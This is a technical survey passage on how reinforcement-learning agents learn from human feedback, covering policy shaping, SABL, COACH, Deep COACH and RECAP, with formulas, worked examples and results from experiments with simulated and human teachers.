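*GUIDE* (2024) moved back towards treating human feedback as reward. The person gives a continuous score from −1 to 1 while the agent plays, and the algorithm adds this score to the game's own, much rarer rewards. A neural network learns to predict the scores so that it can take over when the person leaves. The game's rewards also help define the goal, whereas in the dog experiments only the person's feedback did. But the shaping theorem still doesn't guarantee that adding such scores leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

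The network also has to treat every score as measuring the same quantity. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against this assumption in general, because a person's feedback may concern a particular action, a misunderstanding of the goal or a general preference.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found that the 50 people who had scored agents with this system often gave very similar behaviour quite different scores, even when the same person was scoring. They think that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later penalise it for not heading to the goal. Their plots show the inconsistency clearly but do not mark when each score was given, so lapses of attention could account for some of it.

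Their remedy uses the scores only to compare clips that are close together in time. They take ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds of play, and compare the scores in all 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the range, they count the pair as a tie. They then fit a reward model that tends to give the preferred clip in each pair the higher reward. A version that pools the models of many people performed better than training on the raw scores, and in the more complex games it also outperformed rewards designed by experts.

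Comparing scores within five seconds removes a person's general lean towards praise, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the difference. For the same reason, the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the learned scale. If the model assigns positive rewards to most behaviour and the game ends at the goal, a far-sighted agent could again earn more reward by not finishing. The designer has to set the zero point or rely on the game's own reward to make finishing worthwhile.

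Researchers often test such methods with simulated feedback calculated from a programmed reward, which hides much of this difficulty. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had eight people rate clips of simulated agents. The raters often gave different ratings to clips with almost the same programmed reward, while the simulated ratings did not vary in this way.

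## Feedback and silence as evidence about the right action: policy shaping and SABL

TAMER avoids reward cycles by using only the next response, but it still treats each key press as an amount of approval. In 2013 and 2014, two groups of researchers instead used key presses as evidence about which action is right. Policy shaping combines this evidence with what an agent learns from a task's own rewards. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) relies on the teacher alone, and also treats the teacher's silence as evidence. The action-signalling learners in the virtual dog experiments use similar ideas.

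### Counting approvals and disapprovals

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced the method in *Policy Shaping* (2013). The teacher labels an action "right" or "wrong" after seeing it. The algorithm, called Advise, assumes that each label is correct with a fixed probability C, the teacher's consistency. For every action in every state, it keeps a surplus Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

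P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

At C = 0.8, a surplus of one gives a probability of 0.8. A surplus of two gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and a surplus of minus two gives about 0.06. If C is 0.5, the teacher labels at random, and the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how many labels the teacher gives.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose an action has r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. The probability of those labels is proportional to C^r(1 − C)^w if the action is right and to (1 − C)^r C^w if it is wrong. Each "wrong" label cancels one "right" label, so the result depends only on the difference r − w. Twelve "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones therefore count the same as two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones.

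When a state offers several actions, Griffith and colleagues assume the teacher considers only one of them right, so approval of one action lowers the probability that the others are right. At C = 0.8, each extra approval multiplies an action's odds by four. If one of four actions has two more approvals than disapprovals and the others have no labels, the probability that it is the right one is 16/19, or 0.84.

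Meanwhile, the agent learns from the game's rewards by Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The agent samples from these ranges many times and counts how often each action comes out best, which gives it a second set of probabilities. It multiplies these by the probabilities from the teacher's labels and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

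Suppose the agent can go left or right, and its own experience gives left a probability of 0.2. The teacher's labels give left 0.94. The products are about 0.188 for left and 0.047 for right, so the agent goes left with a probability of 0.8. If further experience made it much surer that right was better, it would overrule the teacher.

The agent never uses the labels in its estimates of future reward. On the three-cell row, approval of the step from cell 2 to cell 3 makes the agent more likely to take that step, but gives it no reason to step back from cell 3 to earn the approval again. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* therefore classifies policy shaping as guidance, separately from methods that add to the reward.

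### Tests with simulated and human teachers

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert each label into a number. Reward shaping adds the number to the game's reward. Action biasing adds it to an action's score only when the agent is choosing what to do. Control sharing makes some of the agent's choices by picking the action with the best feedback so far.

The agents played 300 games of a small Pac-Man, with two food pellets and one ghost, or a small Frogger, with two cars and two water hazards. A program that knew the right actions gave the feedback in place of a teacher. In one version it commented on every move and was always correct. In another it commented on half of the moves and was correct 80% of the time. The table shows how much each method gained over an agent without feedback, relative to the maximum possible reward.

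| Method | Pac-Man, perfect teacher | Frogger, perfect teacher | Pac-Man, fallible teacher | Frogger, fallible teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Advise did best with the perfect teacher, but action biasing beat it in Pac-Man with the fallible one. The researchers also tested teachers who commented rarely or almost at random. In those tests, each of the other methods did worse than learning without feedback at least once, but Advise never did clearly worse.

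Reward shaping also produced loops. When labels were rare or wrong, the Frogger agent could loop forever if a label was worth more than 1, so the researchers had to keep the value at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until the ghost approached.

On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, while the other methods made almost no difference. The researchers had tuned those methods on the small board and say that retuning them could have restored the benefit. Advise needs only an estimate of C, which does not depend on the size of the game. But the simulated teacher labelled half of the agent's moves over 50,000 games, which no person would do.

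In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the program with 26 volunteers, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers then gave each person's labels to a learning agent, with C set to 0.7, and measured its average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
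|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do better than people. It knew one policy that always won, and it labelled any other move as wrong, even if that move was also a good way to win. People were better teachers partly because they accepted several good strategies, which did not fit the assumption that each state has only one right action. The researchers compared people with a program and with no teacher, but did not test whether the same people's labels would have worked less well as rewards.

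### When silence is evidence

Policy shaping learns nothing from an action the teacher ignores. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues argue that silence can be as informative as a reward or a punishment. Many dog trainers give a treat for correct behaviour and do nothing after a mistake, so their silence suggests a mistake. If a trainer only scolds, silence suggests the dog was right.

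Their algorithm, SABL, describes a teacher with three numbers:

- the error rate ε, the probability that the teacher misjudges whether an action was right;
- μ₊, the probability that the teacher stays silent after judging an action right;
- μ₋, the probability that the teacher stays silent after judging an action wrong.

Together they determine how likely each response is.

| Response | After a right action | After a wrong action |
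|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

Suppose a teacher misjudges one action in ten, stays silent after 80% of the actions they think are right, and stays silent after only 10% of those they think are wrong. The probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 after a right action and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 after a wrong one, so silence is about 4.3 times as likely after a right action. If the learner has two possible actions and starts at even odds, one silence raises the probability that it acted correctly to 0.81, and a second silence after the same action raises it to 0.95.

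A reward from this teacher is nine times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, so it is stronger evidence than one silence but weaker than two. If we swap the two silence rates, silence becomes 4.3 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. When the rates are equal, silence is not evidence about whether the action was right, as policy shaping assumes. SABL then uses explicit labels the same way Advise does, with C = 1 − ε.

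Even if a learner that averages its rewards counted silence as a small reward, each silence would still lower its estimate of a praised action. A SABL learner instead becomes more confident that an action is right each time a teacher who mainly punishes responds to it with silence. Such a learner could have correctly interpreted the silence of Cobot's contented users, as long as it knew they were contented.

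### How people divide praise, punishment and silence

Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to teach an animated dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edges, and the dog had to run up, down, left or right towards it. People could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

The researchers counted how often teachers responded to right and wrong moves. Teachers with a balanced strategy responded to more than half of each. Reward-focused teachers usually responded to right moves but not to wrong ones, and punishment-focused teachers did the reverse. Inactive teachers ignored most moves of both kinds. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) repeated the task on Mechanical Turk in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, drawing the learner as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

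| Strategy | Volunteers' sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | 3 | 10 |

The two groups differed mainly because many of the volunteers came from dog-training forums. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy. The Mechanical Turk workers also earned a bonus if their learner reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to give feedback on every action. Changing the learner's appearance made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry, but this difference could be due to chance.

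In these short sessions, then, silence usually meant "wrong" if it meant anything. In the Pac-Man study, however, where participants stayed silent about 30% of the time, the agent learned faster when Cederborg and colleagues counted silence as approval than when they counted it as disapproval. This was true even for people who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

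However, Cederborg and colleagues also found that labelling every move in the videos as good worked better than labelling every move as bad. The people playing in the videos made better moves than random ones, so an agent could benefit from counting silence as approval even if the teachers had meant nothing by it.

Telling people what silence would mean did not improve their teaching. Half of the volunteers were told that Pac-Man would take silence as a sign that it had made no mistake, and to press "correct" only when sure it had taken the best action. The agents that learned from their labels averaged 447 and 371 on the two boards, compared with 462 and 413 when teachers had no such instructions. These teachers may have withheld approval from moves that were good enough. With the opposite instructions, the averages were 459 and 410, almost the same as with none.

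### Working out the strategy during training

SABL needs to know a teacher's silence rates in advance. An extended version, I-SABL, estimates them during training. Once rewards and punishments have shown which action is right in some situations, the learner can check how often the teacher stayed silent there after right actions and after wrong ones. It then uses those rates to interpret silence in other situations, which may reveal more right actions and improve the estimate of the rates. The learner keeps re-estimating the rates and reinterpreting silence until its policy stops changing.

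In each situation, the learner picks the action with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences)

where α is the weight of an explicit label and β the weight of a silence. If the learner knew the rates in the example above, α would be ln 9, or about 2.2, and β would be ln 4.3, or about 1.5. For a reward-focused teacher, β is negative, so each silence counts against the action. Because the learner does not know the rates, it averages β over all possible combinations, giving more weight to those that fit the teacher's record.

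In the first study with volunteers, Loftin and colleagues compared plain SABL with two learners that counted a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the averaging learners.

The researchers had set SABL's two silence rates to be equal, so its advantage came from how it used explicit feedback. SABL's confidence grows with every reward, whereas a learner that averages feedback gets the same value from five rewards as from one. SABL also used only the last key press after each move, so people could correct a slip, while the other learners added up all the presses. The researchers did not test these two differences separately. The averaging learners had no loops to exploit, because the dog's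 move did not affect where the next rat appeared.

In the second study, most participants had experience training dogs. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for plain SABL, which ignored silence. The two did about equally well until they had learned three-quarters of the task, probably because I-SABL needed that much feedback to infer what silence meant. The results cover only people who finished training at least one dog (71 of 126 in the first study and 26 of 43 in the second).

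### When the model of the teacher is wrong

Griffith and colleagues tested wrong values of C with a simulated teacher whose true consistency was 0.8. When Advise assumed 0.55, it learned almost nothing from the feedback, because a surplus of two then gives a probability of only 0.60. When it assumed 1, it learned faster than with the true value. But overestimating C is risky when labels are rare, because a single mistaken label then counts as proof and may never be corrected.

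Few designers would know the true value of C. In the dog-and-rats task, about 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit responses were wrong, and 3.4% were wrong in one of the Mechanical Turk studies, so C was well above the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed. In the faster mountain-car task, Bignold and colleagues found that people's judgements of the last action were only about half as accurate as their suggestions for the next one. They think the main reason was delay. People had half a second to respond, and a late "correct" was applied to the car's next action, while a late "accelerate left" was usually still good advice.

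A fixed C also treats mistakes as independent, which Cederborg and colleagues call an approximation. Someone who misjudges a position once will probably misjudge it again, so five labels of that position from the same person may contain little more information than one.

Wrong silence rates can impair learning more than a wrong C. Loftin and colleagues tested the effect of wrong rates with simulated teachers on a grid of 225 cells, where the learner had to work out which of 48 goals the teacher intended and which of two kinds of obstacle to avoid. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the target policy.

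| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence slowed learning, but misreading it usually prevented learning. A learner that assumes its teacher is punishment-focused treats silence as approval, even after a mistake. With the rates in this experiment, two such silences outweigh an explicit reward. When the assumption was right, the learner needed only 11 explicit responses from the punishment-focused teacher because it learned the rest from that teacher's silence.

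With the balanced and reward-focused teachers, I-SABL did nearly as well as a correctly informed learner, but it assumes that a teacher's strategy stays the same throughout. In the first volunteer study, about 15% of sessions began with one strategy and ended with another. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. One participant ignored mistakes while the dog was new to the task, then punished them once it had "learned".

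Suppose a teacher ignores 10% of right moves and 80% of wrong ones in the first half of a session, then reverses the two rates. If the learner makes equal numbers of right and wrong moves in each half, it finds that the teacher ignored 45% of both and treats silence as uninformative, although silence was strong evidence throughout. Loftin and colleagues suggest extending the model to allow for such changes. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, question the broader assumption that feedback does not depend on the learner's current behavior.

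Larger tasks have too many policies to consider one by one. In the dog-and-rats task, four possible directions at each of 12 points give about 17 million policies. SABL can handle each point separately because the dog's choice at one point doesn't affect the others, but it then learns nothing about one point from feedback on another. On the grid, Loftin and colleagues wanted the learner to infer the whole route from feedback on a few steps. Four moves in each of 225 cells give about 10^135 possible policies, so they listed 192 sensible ones and let the learner choose among those. The learner cannot learn a policy that is missing from the list.

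In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz avoid such a list by training a neural network to estimate how likely an action is to be right. The network can generalise to situations the teacher has never labelled. Because any label might be a mistake, they treat the correct answer as unknown. In simulations, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives on average.

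### Estimating each teacher's reliability

Griffith and colleagues left estimating C during training to later research. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate it for each teacher in a group. Their algorithm starts with a guess about how reliable each teacher is and uses the labels to estimate which actions are right. It then checks how often each teacher agreed with those estimates, updates the reliabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

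Weighting teachers in this way can make use of even a teacher who is usually wrong. Suppose teachers with consistencies of 0.9 and 0.6 call an action right, and one with a consistency of 0.2 calls it wrong. A simple count gives odds of two to one that the action is right. The policy-shaping formula counts the third teacher's "wrong" in the action's favour, so the three labels multiply the odds by 9, 1.5 and 4, which gives 54 to 1.

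After each episode, the algorithm requests feedback on only the moves with the most uncertainty, to save the teachers' time. Erskine and colleagues tested it in three simple games and a simulation of blood-sugar control in type 1 diabetes. This way of choosing moves sped up learning in most of the tasks, and the method outperformed the alternatives in the diabetes simulation. However, a trained program supplied all the feedback, so the tests don't show how well the method would estimate people's reliability.

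Agreement between teachers is not enough to establish who is reliable. If most of them share a misconception, the algorithm could rate the few who are right as unreliable. With one teacher, two possible actions and no other information, it cannot distinguish a teacher who is always wrong from one who is always right about the opposite policy. Combining the teachers' labels with what the agent has learned from the task's rewards helps, but a learner that depends entirely on feedback cannot do this.

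A single reliability value, C, for each person may also be too simple. The inconsistent scores that Ji and Chen found may partly reflect people changing their minds about what the agent should do, and a single C would treat such a change as random error.

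## COACH: feedback that depends on how the learner already behaves

TAMER, policy shaping and SABL all assume that a teacher's response to an action does not depend on how the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption and found that people praised or criticised the same action depending on whether it was an improvement. They then designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour.

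### The same step by three dogs

Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Before training, they saw examples of three kinds of dog. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells. An "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, starting with a step to the left. A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

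Each person watched three walks and responded to every step with a slider, which the researchers scored from −50 for the worst punishment to 50 for the best reward. The dog followed a script. Its first two walks were bad, alright or good, and its third was always "alright", so it seemed to be improving, staying the same or getting worse. The table shows how people responded to the first step of the third walk.

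| Dog | First two walks | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Getting worse | good | −10.8 | −18 |

Responses to the improving dog differed significantly from responses to the other two dogs, but responses to those two did not differ detectably from each other. Fatigue could explain why teachers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it would not explain a change from praise to criticism.

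A fixed reward function must give this step a single number, which can't match both a median of 24 and a median of −23.5. A fixed label of "right" or "wrong" has the same problem. Suppose a teacher approves of the detour five times while the dog is learning to avoid the green cells, then disapproves of it four times to make the dog look for a shorter route. Policy shaping counts one more approval than disapproval, so with C = 0.8 it still gives the detour a 0.8 probability of being right, even though the last four responses were disapprovals. TAMER can adjust faster if it gives recent feedback more weight, as Knox and Stone recommend.

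MacGlashan and colleagues note that animal trainers learn to give this kind of feedback deliberately. Trainers praise a good action less as it becomes a habit, and respond more strongly to a large improvement than to a small one. They also reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then punish it once the animal can do better.

### The advantage function

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the learner's current policy would do on average in the same situation:

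A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π. V^π(s) is the average of these values over the available actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one.

Suppose the learner has two actions, a right one with a value of 1 and a wrong one with a value of 0. If it chooses the right one with probability p, its average value is p, so the right action has an advantage of 1 − p and the wrong one has an advantage of −p.

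| Chance of the right action | Advantage of the right action | Advantage of the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

A teacher whose feedback followed this table would gradually stop praising the right action and respond more strongly to a lapse. Cobot's most active trainers may have done something similar. The virtual dogs' teachers also gave smaller rewards over time, but they still gave praise well above zero after days of perfect behaviour, when a correct step would have had zero advantage.

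With three actions, the sign of an action's advantage can change as well. Suppose the best action is worth 1, the second-best 0.6 and the worst 0. The second-best action's advantage is about 0.6 if the learner nearly always takes the worst action, about zero if it nearly always takes the second-best, and about −0.4 if it nearly always takes the best.

These cases correspond to the improving dog, the dog that got worse and the steady dog. The advantage predicts the right sign for the first two, but it predicts no feedback for the steady dog's step, which people punished. All the participants had seen that a better route existed, and those with a steady dog had already responded to the same step twice without changing the dog's behavior, which may have annoyed them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence that it matches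 the advantage.

Feedback that matched the advantage would not create positive reward cycles, because the advantages in any state average zero when weighted by how often the learner takes each action. In the two-action example at p = 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If the learner on the three-cell row had settled into shuttling, its teacher would give no feedback for either step of the loop and would praise it only for going through the door.

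### How COACH changes the policy

Like Cobot, COACH uses a policy-gradient method. The simplest form of this method stores a preference θ for each action in each state, and gives actions with higher preferences a higher probability. The gradient, ∇π(s, a), lists how much a small change in each preference would change the probability of action a in state s.

A policy-gradient learner increases its return by changing its preferences in proportion to ∇π(s, a) × Q^π(s, a), summed over the actions. But it can try only one action at a time, and it tries the likely ones more often. To correct for this uneven sampling, it divides each change by π(s, a), the probability of the action it took.

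The learner can also subtract V^π(s) from every action's value, which leaves each action's advantage. This doesn't alter the average change, because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so shifting every action's value by the same amount favours none of them.

In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) uses rewards to estimate how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. COACH has no such critic. It puts the person's feedback f in place of the advantage:

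Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

If the earlier two-action learner has a learning rate α of 1, feedback of 0.5 for the right action at p = 0.5 raises that action's probability to 0.62. At p = 0.9, feedback of 0.1 for the right action raises it only to 0.902. But if the learner takes the wrong action at p = 0.9 and receives −0.9, the probability of the right action rises to 0.98. A learner that is nearly always right therefore learns much more from punishment for a mistake than from further praise. Silence from the teacher counts as f = 0, so it doesn't change the probabilities.

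MacGlashan and colleagues show that if a person's feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. The teacher would need to know the learner's probability of taking each action to give exactly this feedback. In practice, people have to estimate these probabilities from the learner's behaviour.

People also respond late, and may want to judge a whole sequence of actions. COACH therefore applies feedback to an action a fixed number of steps back, and to earlier ones with a weight that shrinks by a factor λ for each further step. Seen from the side of a single action, this gives it a total credit of

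f₀ + λf₁ + λ²f₂ + …

which is the formula for the return with λ in place of γ. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, prove that the later terms average zero if the feedback is the advantage, so adding them does no harm. But if a teacher goes on giving the same praise for every correct step, a λ close to 1 turns COACH into a reward-maximising learner, and reward cycles can return.

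### Simulations with three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on an eight-by-five grid. The start and the goal were at opposite ends of one edge, with six forbidden cells between them. The researchers ran every combination of learner and feedback 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: 5 for the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell, otherwise 0 | Did best | Could fail to learn | Did poorly with λ = 0, reasonably with λ = 0.9 |
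| Action: the same, plus 1 for each correct move | Did poorly because of reward cycles | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| Improvement: the advantage under the learner's current policy | Slow; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Q-learning failed in the second row for the same reason as on the three-cell row. Its discount factor was 0.99, so stepping back and forth next to the goal forever was worth about 50, compared with 5 for finishing.

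COACH was the only learner that could handle all three kinds of feedback, although it needed a different λ for the first. The third test favoured COACH because a program calculated the exact advantage from the learner's own probabilities, which no person could do. The test may also have been unfair to TAMER, because the published rule for its simplified version adds a fifth of each response to the estimate, whereas TAMER normally moves its estimate towards the response.

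Shah and colleagues later found that Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback on a ten-by-ten grid, including a simple 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. They argue that the target policy must be the best policy under this 1-or-0 feedback, because it earns 1 on every step. This holds if the task never ends. If the task ends at the goal, a learner can earn more by delaying its arrival there, which may be why the two studies disagree.

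They also found a flaw in COACH, which gives equal weight to what happens early and late in an attempt, as if γ were 1. In their example, going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 immediately. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH would choose left at any γ when the feedback consists of those rewards. Their variant, E-COACH, discounts later feedback, and they prove that it converges with rewards, correctness labels or advantages, though the proof for labels again assumes an endless task.

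### Training a robot in two minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH outside a simulation by using it to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or stay still. One of the researchers acted as the trainer, using a game controller to give feedback of 1, 4 or −1.

The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. For the hardest, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed the button worth 4. That button had a λ of 0.9999, so actions from a minute earlier still received about 83% of the credit. With the other two buttons, actions from one second earlier received about a fifth. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

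TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several parts, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and then to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it started to move forward.

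A TAMER agent learns to predict the feedback for each action. If it predicts 4 for staying and 3 for moving, a single reward of 1 for staying is less than predicted and might lower that estimate to 2.5, leaving moving with the higher estimate. People who reduce their praise for a learned action could therefore make a TAMER agent unlearn it, whereas praise of any size strengthens the action in COACH.

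This demonstration shows that the method can work on a real robot, but not that ordinary people could use it. The trainer knew the algorithm and chose training techniques that suited it, some of which TAMER does not support.

### Deep COACH

The robot relied on hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced these with a neural network and trained an agent in the video game Minecraft. Before any teaching, part of the network learned to compress 10,000 images of the room, so the trainer's feedback only had to adjust the small remaining part.

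Deep COACH stores each response with up to ten of the steps before it, and reuses these records many times. It also keeps the action probabilities close to equal. Because the agent always takes the most likely action, a few responses are then enough to change what it does. This matters because a trainer who sees no effect may give up.

Two of the researchers taught the Deep COACH agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback responses. The original COACH, with a simpler model, failed at both. Deep TAMER reached the block reliably, but on patrol it stopped often and sometimes got stuck turning left and right. It spread each response over several recent actions, so feedback on one turn also affected the opposite one. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both sometimes forgot what they had learned, but Deep COACH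 almost always recovered, while Deep TAMER did not in some trials.

The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, and almost none by the end of the patrol task. This decline is expected if feedback follows the advantage, but both trainers knew the theory. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with non-expert teachers for later research.

### What a teacher can know about the learner

Deep COACH also makes the learner's policy harder to judge. Suppose the agent gives the right action a probability of 0.4 and each of two wrong ones 0.3. If the right action is worth 1 and the others 0, its advantage is 0.6. But the agent always takes its most probable action, so a trainer would see the right one every time, reasonably conclude that the agent had learned it, and stop praising it.

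Stored feedback can also go out of date. The algorithm corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take an action, but not for changes in how the trainer would now judge that action. Praise for a detour would keep strengthening it even after the agent found a shorter route. Even when feedback isn't stored, a trainer who hasn't noticed the agent's recent improvement may judge an action by an outdated standard.

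COACH also learns only from the actions it tries. Najar and Chetouani point out that a teacher giving evaluative feedback judges the action performed, while one giving corrective feedback also shows the right action. When a teacher punishes one of several actions, COACH in its simplest form raises its preferences for the others in proportion to how likely they already were, so a right action that it rarely tries gains little.

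Later research supports the idea that people's standards change during training, but tests it less directly than the dog experiment. Ji and Chen compare scores only when they are within five seconds of each other, because people often score similar behaviour inconsistently. Agents performed worse when trained on comparisons from across the whole session. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* uses the same idea by offering finer grades for poor behaviour early in training, when most behaviour is poor. Neither study showed people the same action by learners with different histories, so people's standards could have changed for reasons other than the learner's policy, such as a better understanding of the task.

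*GUIDE* also suggests that designers can sometimes do without the advantage, since it got good results by adding people's scores directly to a game's rewards. Its trainers gave scores by holding the mouse over a scale, so a contented trainer who left the mouse still would keep sending praise, whereas one who stopped pressing a button would send nothing.

### Letting a program calculate the advantage

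Some recent robot systems use advantages without asking people to estimate them. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence. A person records whether each attempt succeeded and can take over the controls to correct a mistake. A neural network learns from the outcomes to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. If it predicts 40 steps and, ten steps later, predicts 20, the robot is ten steps ahead of expectation, so its actions had a positive advantage.

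RECAP reduces each advantage to a positive or negative label and trains the robot's policy on all the recorded actions with their labels. In use, the robot receives the "positive" label and produces the kind of action that had that label in training. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

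The person no longer needs to know how the robot usually behaves, because the network learns this from the records. But the network learns only from the final outcome, so the person cannot praise a promising step in an attempt that later fails.

By contrast, two adaptations of RECAP, described in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), label every human correction as positive, whatever advantage the network estimates. In the second, the robot's own actions get this label only if they rank in the top 30%. Both systems therefore treat a correction as a direct instruction, even if the network predicts that it will slow the robot down.

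## Learners that reason about the teacher's purpose

SABL and COACH model how a teacher responds, but not what the teacher hopes to achieve by responding. People often consider the teacher's goal. A toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair may realise that she wants to keep him away from the shiny knife on the counter above. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Social is special* to argue that people should learn differently from a teacher's rewards than from those of the physical world, because the teacher chooses rewards with the learner in mind.

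### Honey, bees and praise

The argument starts from the difference between reward and value. A reward is a pleasant experience, such as the taste of honey. A value is a learned prediction of the rewards to come, like Q(s, a). Opening a jar of honey has a high value because it leads to that taste, even though opening the jar is not pleasant in itself.

The physical world provides only rewards, so an animal looking for honey has to work out the values of different paths for itself, but a teacher may already know them. Ho and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways to use a teacher's response. They call the reward reading "reward feedback". With "value feedback", a form of the communicative reading, the learner treats praise as a comment on the action's value and revises its estimate of that value directly.

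Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get praise, she has no reason to share when he leaves the room, and will gradually stop. If she takes the praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile, his absence gives her no reason to think it is less worthwhile. She may also come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. A standard reinforcement-learning agent could not develop a new enjoyment like this, because its designer fixes what counts as rewarding.

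Value feedback also lets a learner infer more from each response. Climbing onto the chair, climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife form a plan, so their values depend on one another. If climbing onto the chair has a low value, the toddler can infer that something later in the plan is bad. A learner that associated the scolding with nearby objects might avoid the refrigerator too.

The evidence that people learn this way is mostly indirect, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested it with rewards and punishments. They rely partly on cases where behaviour outlasts the feedback. In a 2011 experiment, researchers gave children stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, these children still ate more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. But the children may have come to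 like the taste by eating more of the vegetable, and the effect lasted with stickers, an ordinary incentive, as well as with praise.

Other studies observed mothers and young children at home and found that children were more likely to follow rules on their own if their mothers had used mild, infrequent feedback. If children learned only from the size of the incentive, stronger feedback should have taught them more. However, children who accept rules easily may need less scolding.

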